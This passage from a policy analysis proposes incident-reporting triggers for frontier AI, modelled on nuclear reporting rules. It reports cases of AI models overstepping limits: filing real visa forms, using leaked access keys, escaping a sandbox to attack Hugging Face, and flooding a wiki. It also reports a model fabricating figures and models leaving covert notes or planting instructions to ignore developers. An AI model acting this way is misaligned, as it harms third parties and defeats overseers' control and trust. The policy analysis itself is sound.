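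| Evaluation score past the developer's own threshold | Breach of a limit in the technical specifications | The test result | The developer can raise the threshold or change the test | Not usefully |
| Near miss | Event that could have prevented a safety function | A judgement about what would have happened | People can imagine endless near misses | Only if the law names specific facts |

### Triggers that could become law now

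An agent acts outside its authorised scope when it does something that its instructions and permissions do not allow. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an example that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. It did not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live website, submitting 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure.

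The state laws' harm-based conditions would not cover this case, because the applications injured nobody. But staff could tell that the model had exceeded its instructions if they compared those instructions with a log of its actions, much as plant staff compare a maintenance log with the technical specifications.

It is less clear whether an agent asked to research a company may open an account on the company's website. A trigger that covered every departure from instructions would include saving a file in the wrong folder. A law could avoid most of these cases by covering only actions that affect other people's computers or accounts. Developers already test for similar behaviour. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evaluations of whether agents attack infrastructure outside their authorised task.

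Safeguards are harder to cover with a single reporting rule because some fail routinely. A filter for dangerous questions will miss a few, so a regulator would have to set an acceptable failure rate before it could require reports. Failures of isolation are easier to judge because, for example, an agent in a sandbox either reached the internet or did not.

*OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, describes a failure of isolation between training runs at OpenAI. Models in training used Artifactory, an internal software store, to leave notes for other runs, and agents in those runs used the notes to improve their answers. OpenAI had assumed that the runs were independent. Staff could have reported this failure without deciding whether it had made a catastrophe more likely.

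A running agent that nobody can monitor is the AI counterpart of a nuclear plant's severed emergency telephone line. A law should distinguish this loss of monitoring from a working monitor that misses something. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, warns that monitoring can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity, so a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did.

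A rule requiring developers to report every monitoring outage would favour careless companies, because a developer that never monitored its agents would have no outages to report. Legislators would first have to require a minimum level of monitoring. Even before setting that minimum, they could require developers to report agents that disable or evade existing monitoring.

### Triggers that need an agreed baseline

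The nuclear trigger for unanalyzed conditions is attractive because it covers surprises. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of one in *openai shares some alignment problems*. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved a geometry conjecture. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations "had not captured".

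To apply such a trigger, staff would compare the behaviour with the developer's risk assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases these assessments on evaluations, expert advice, outside research and, where relevant, investigations of earlier incidents. The laws do not specify how detailed an assessment must be. A company that wrote only that its agents might circumvent oversight could claim to have foreseen almost any misbehaviour, whereas almost anything outside a list of ten precise scenarios would count as new. A regulator would therefore first have to require every developer to state which tools, permissions and lengths of unsupervised work it had assessed.

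New capabilities raise a similar problem. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a bill introduced in the US House on 25 June that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Officials could then learn about a model before anything went wrong. But without a common test of what is dangerous, two developers could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models.

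Crossing an evaluation threshold is less like exceeding a reactor's numerical limit than it may appear, because an AI developer chooses both the threshold and the test, whereas the NRC approves a plant's technical specifications. Legislators could already require a developer to report when a model crosses a threshold the developer has published, but officials could not easily compare the reports, and every developer would have a reason to set its thresholds higher.

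It is also hard to tell when one flaw has defeated several safeguards. Before anything fails, nuclear engineers decide which sets of equipment are independent, but AI safeguards can share weaknesses that nobody has identified. For example, Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation also persuaded some of Anthropic's monitors. Finding such a connection can take weeks, so this trigger works better for deciding which events need a full report than for a report due within a few days.

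Wei and Heim place near misses in a sequence of four stages. Applied to a sandbox, the hazard would be a vulnerability in its software. Running a capable agent there would create a situation in which the agent could exploit it. If the agent escaped but did no damage, that would be a near miss, and if it broke into another company's systems, that would be a harm event.

Engineers know what the wrong lubricant does to a pump, so the NRC can ask whether a safety function would reasonably have been expected to fail. Nobody can predict as confidently what an escaped AI agent would have done if staff had not stopped it. Legislators could avoid having to make that prediction by making the escape itself reportable.

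### Proposals for reform

Arnold and Llerena would base triggers on the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, or reveal safety or security failures. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even without harm. Deception would still be enough to require a report, but an event could qualify without it.

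They would also give an agency limited power to revise the list. Some events will become less important to report once experts understand them, and new kinds will appear. The NRC used its own rulemaking power this way when it dropped reports it no longer needed.

Their test is a good guide for the people who write the rules, but it works poorly when a company has to decide for itself whether to report an event. The company would have to guess what officials already knew, and could often argue that nobody had learned anything new from the event. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not disclosing the DseWiki incident. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the company said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

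GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold. It recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious events, and developers would have to keep specified data. Regulators would check that developers had made the changes they promised and would share the lessons across the industry.

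GovAI also recommends testing a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. This could ease the conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim describe. The protection would need limits, or a company could report a breach just to escape responsibility for it.

Wei and Heim do not propose a single system. They set out seven choices for designing one:

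- its goal
- who sends and receives reports
- the type of incident
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is mandatory
- who may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

They suggest that a government with two conflicting goals may need two reporting systems. Their main nuclear example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. AI regulators could use separate systems for events in developers' own tests and events in products that other companies build on the developers' models, because different people hold the evidence.

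One study estimated that US reporting systems captured 91 percent of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. A separate channel for victims to report AI incidents would be useful too, since Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew about it.

Federal policy is changing quickly. Hoefer reports that after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. Immediate disclosure sounds stricter than any state's deadline, but developers also need to know which incidents they must disclose.

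Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and would override some state reporting laws. Outside evaluators would also have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. In CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. Overriding the state laws could leave officials with less information if the federal definition of a major incident were just as narrow.

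California may also go further. On 18 November 2026, it published recommendations for new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI has begun to publish reports that no law clearly requires. On 5 September 2026, after the press reported on DseWiki, it promised a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

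Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible case, and the company's safety and alignment teams then decide whether to investigate and disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no timetable for larger investigations.

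The Hugging Face attack would have gone on OpenAI's reporting track without a timetable, which is intended for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)). The public may therefore wait longest to hear about the most serious events, whereas the NRC sets its shortest deadlines for emergencies. A long investigation can be justified, but a company can still send a short notice first.

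The published reports cover what happened, any harm it caused and how staff discovered it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. In one case, a model looking for earnings figures found access keys that other people had exposed online, and it used them without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up. Mediafax dates the incident to 15 May 2026 and says OpenAI found it ten days later.

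In another case, an unreleased model inserted instructions into summaries of its own work, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The incident took place on 18 July, and staff discovered it on 9 August. California's mandatory reporting form has no field for the date of discovery, so OpenAI's voluntary reports are more useful on this point.

These reports show that a developer can describe harmless events in detail, but they do not replace a legal duty to report. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and according to NDTV, it did not present the first six as a full account or as representative of the most serious cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

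### A rule with two tiers

A law could require a little information about many events and much more about a few. Arnold and Llerena favour a similar division, with broad categories for light reports and the narrow categories in today's laws for more demanding ones. The broad tier of such a rule might read:

*A frontier developer must send a short notice within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that, during training, testing, internal use or public use:*

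1. *a model entered or changed a computer system belonging to neither the developer nor the user, and its assigned task did not allow this;*
2. *a model left an environment meant to isolate it, or gained access that the developer had meant to withhold;*
3. *a model disabled or evaded the developer's monitoring; or*
4. *a person or model gained access to model weights without authorisation.*

In the notice, the developer would describe what happened, when, how staff found out and whether it was still going on. The developer could cover events with the same cause in one notice and report the number of repeats every three months. It could also retract a notice. An attempt that a safeguard blocked as intended would not count as a reportable event.

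The narrow tier would require a full report within 60 days if the event caused serious harm, a model broke into someone else's system, a single flaw defeated several safeguards, or the agency asked for a report. Like an LER, the report would cover the cause, the safeguards that still worked, similar earlier events and the corrective actions.

This rule leaves out evaluation scores and gaps in risk assessments. An agency with rulemaking power could add them once it had set common tests and specified what a risk assessment must contain at a minimum.

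Among OpenAI's six cases, the rule would cover the one in which a model used other people's access keys and the two in which models uploaded files to outside websites without permission. It would probably also cover the notes in Artifactory, because they broke the separation between runs. It would miss the two cases in which models altered their own summaries, unless they did so to evade monitoring. Those two are among the most interesting for researchers, so missing them is a real drawback of a rule that legislators could pass now.

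### The case for narrow triggers

A company should know what the law requires before a state can fine it $1 million for a violation. A court can establish that someone has died, but lawyers could argue at length over an agent's "assigned task" or the access that a developer "had meant to withhold". The NRC faced a similar problem with its reporting rules for nuclear plants. It revised its guidelines in 2013, three decades after adopting the two rules, because ambiguities in the previous edition had led to several disputes that it could not resolve quickly. Clarifying them took numerous meetings, even though the plants were licensed and the industry was mature.

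Harm-based laws are less clear than this argument suggests, because lawyers already disagree about what "serious harm" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" mean. A company can also file a short notice with less certainty than a full report, since it can retract the notice. Legislators could penalize only companies that had no reasonable basis for staying silent. Some disputes would remain, and the agency would have to publish examples as it settled them.

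Reporting also takes staff away from other work, possibly during an emergency. The NRC's guidelines emphasise that reporting should not interfere with the safe operation of a plant. Arnold and Llerena propose asking only for a simple notice while staff deal with the event, and for details afterwards. If a notice took four hours to prepare and a developer sent two a week, it would spend 416 hours a year on them, compared with the NRC's estimate of about 700 for a reactor. Full reports would add to a developer's total, but a company with the money to train a frontier model can probably afford the extra staff time.

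Small agencies may struggle more than the companies. If California's Office of Emergency Services received thousands of notices, its staff might overlook an important one. Even the NRC was slow to recognise the importance of one hospital event. A tiered rule reduces the burden, because officials can sort short notices by a few standard fields and study only the serious events closely. Arnold and Llerena would also have states share information with federal officials and draw on outside auditors. Agencies would still need people to read the notices, so a legislature that widened the triggers without funding analysts would gain little from the extra reports.

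If developers had to report every departure from their own safety policies, they might also promise less in order to report less, by raising their thresholds or describing risks more vaguely. A company can already keep its legal commitments separate from its wider practices. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the law, while its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. This separation is proper, but a reporting duty tied to the Frontier Governance Framework would give the company a reason to keep that document narrow.

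The two-tier rule mostly avoids this problem because an agent's entry into a stranger's computer is reportable regardless of the developer's safety policy. A developer could still permit its agents to do anything useful on any website, so almost nothing would fall outside their tasks. The law could prevent this by requiring specific permission for actions that change outside systems.

Wide triggers could penalise the companies that search hardest for problems, since they would have the most to report. A safe harbour would help, as would Arnold and Llerena's suggestion to let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Narrow triggers do not remove the incentive to avoid looking, because a company that does not look for deception is less likely to find any that it must report to California.

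### How many reports there would be

Anthropic's first review found six problematic runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a developer ran its agents a million times a day and the same rate applied, the number of problematic runs would be:

1,000,000 × 6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 43 a day

That is about 15,500 a year from one developer. All US nuclear plants together submitted 165 LERs in 2024.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, suggests a far higher figure. In July 2026, with safeguards off and internet access on, AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. At that rate, a million runs a day would include about 82,000 with unsanctioned actions.

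Neither rate applies to ordinary use. Anthropic's six runs were all hacking exercises, and few people give an agent that kind of task. Four of the six also involved the same fictional company, so they were not independent. But the count leaves out the incident that Anthropic's first search missed.

AISI had removed protections that normally reduce misbehaviour. Its sample was also small, so even under the same conditions the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 4.5 to 14 percent.

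Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Tests may therefore exaggerate some problems, though OpenAI notes that they can also understate them.

Rates can also change sharply from one model to the next. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, but in only 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra. At a million summaries a day, that would be 21,500 daily cases for the first model and 2,700 for the second. An agency that staffed for the first model would have about eight times as many people as it needed for the second.

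The number of reports depends even more on how the law counts events. Anthropic grouped its six runs into three incidents, and grouping runs this way would halve the figure of 43 a day. All six runs had the same cause, the mistaken internet access, so the two-tier rule would allow a single notice for them. The NRC likewise counted the two pump failures caused by marine growth as one event. A developer that repeatedly made the same mistake would report it once and then update the count, but it would have to file a full report for any break-in. Officials would have good reason to want 43 reports a day if each had an unrelated cause.

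### Three events under the two-tier rule

| | DseWiki | Hugging Face | Blocked request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full report | Only if the agency asks | Yes | No |

DseWiki had received only about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents filled it with messages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki belonged to neither OpenAI nor a user. Unless the agents' tasks allowed them to post there, OpenAI would have had to send a notice within 72 hours of learning of the posts. It would have had to do so without first deciding whether they caused serious harm, and even if anyone could edit the wiki.

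One notice would have covered all the posts. A full report would not have been automatically required, since there is no published sign of a break-in or serious harm, but the agency might well have asked why the agents were exchanging messages. But the rule would not guarantee early warning, because if the posts had the same cause as an event OpenAI had already reported, the company could have left them for its next quarterly count.

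The Hugging Face attack would clearly have required both reports. The agents left an isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so its notice would have been due by 24 July at the latest and its full report by 19 September. OpenAI could have said in the notice that the cause was unknown. In the full report, it would have had to explain how the sandbox failed and whether similar events had happened before, both among the gaps Arnold and Llerena listed.

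The rule might even have produced a warning before the attack. If staff had recognised the earlier signs of escape that California's Attorney General alleges, they would have had to report the escape even if it had harmed nobody. But the 72-hour reporting period would have started only once they recognised those signs.

The third case is a user who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent and is stopped by a filter. The developer would not have to send a notice, because the safeguard worked and people ask chatbots forbidden questions all the time. A nuclear plant must call the NRC if its protection system shuts down a critical reactor, even if everything works, but an unplanned shutdown is unusual and shows that something disturbed the plant. It is also routine for an AI agent to be refused access to a website and carry on with its task. If the agent then finds another way in, the developer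 must report it.

If the filter failed and the user received the instructions, the two-tier rule still would not require a notice unless serious harm followed. To close this gap, regulators would have to agree on which answers are dangerous enough to report and how often a filter may fail. They do not yet have that baseline.
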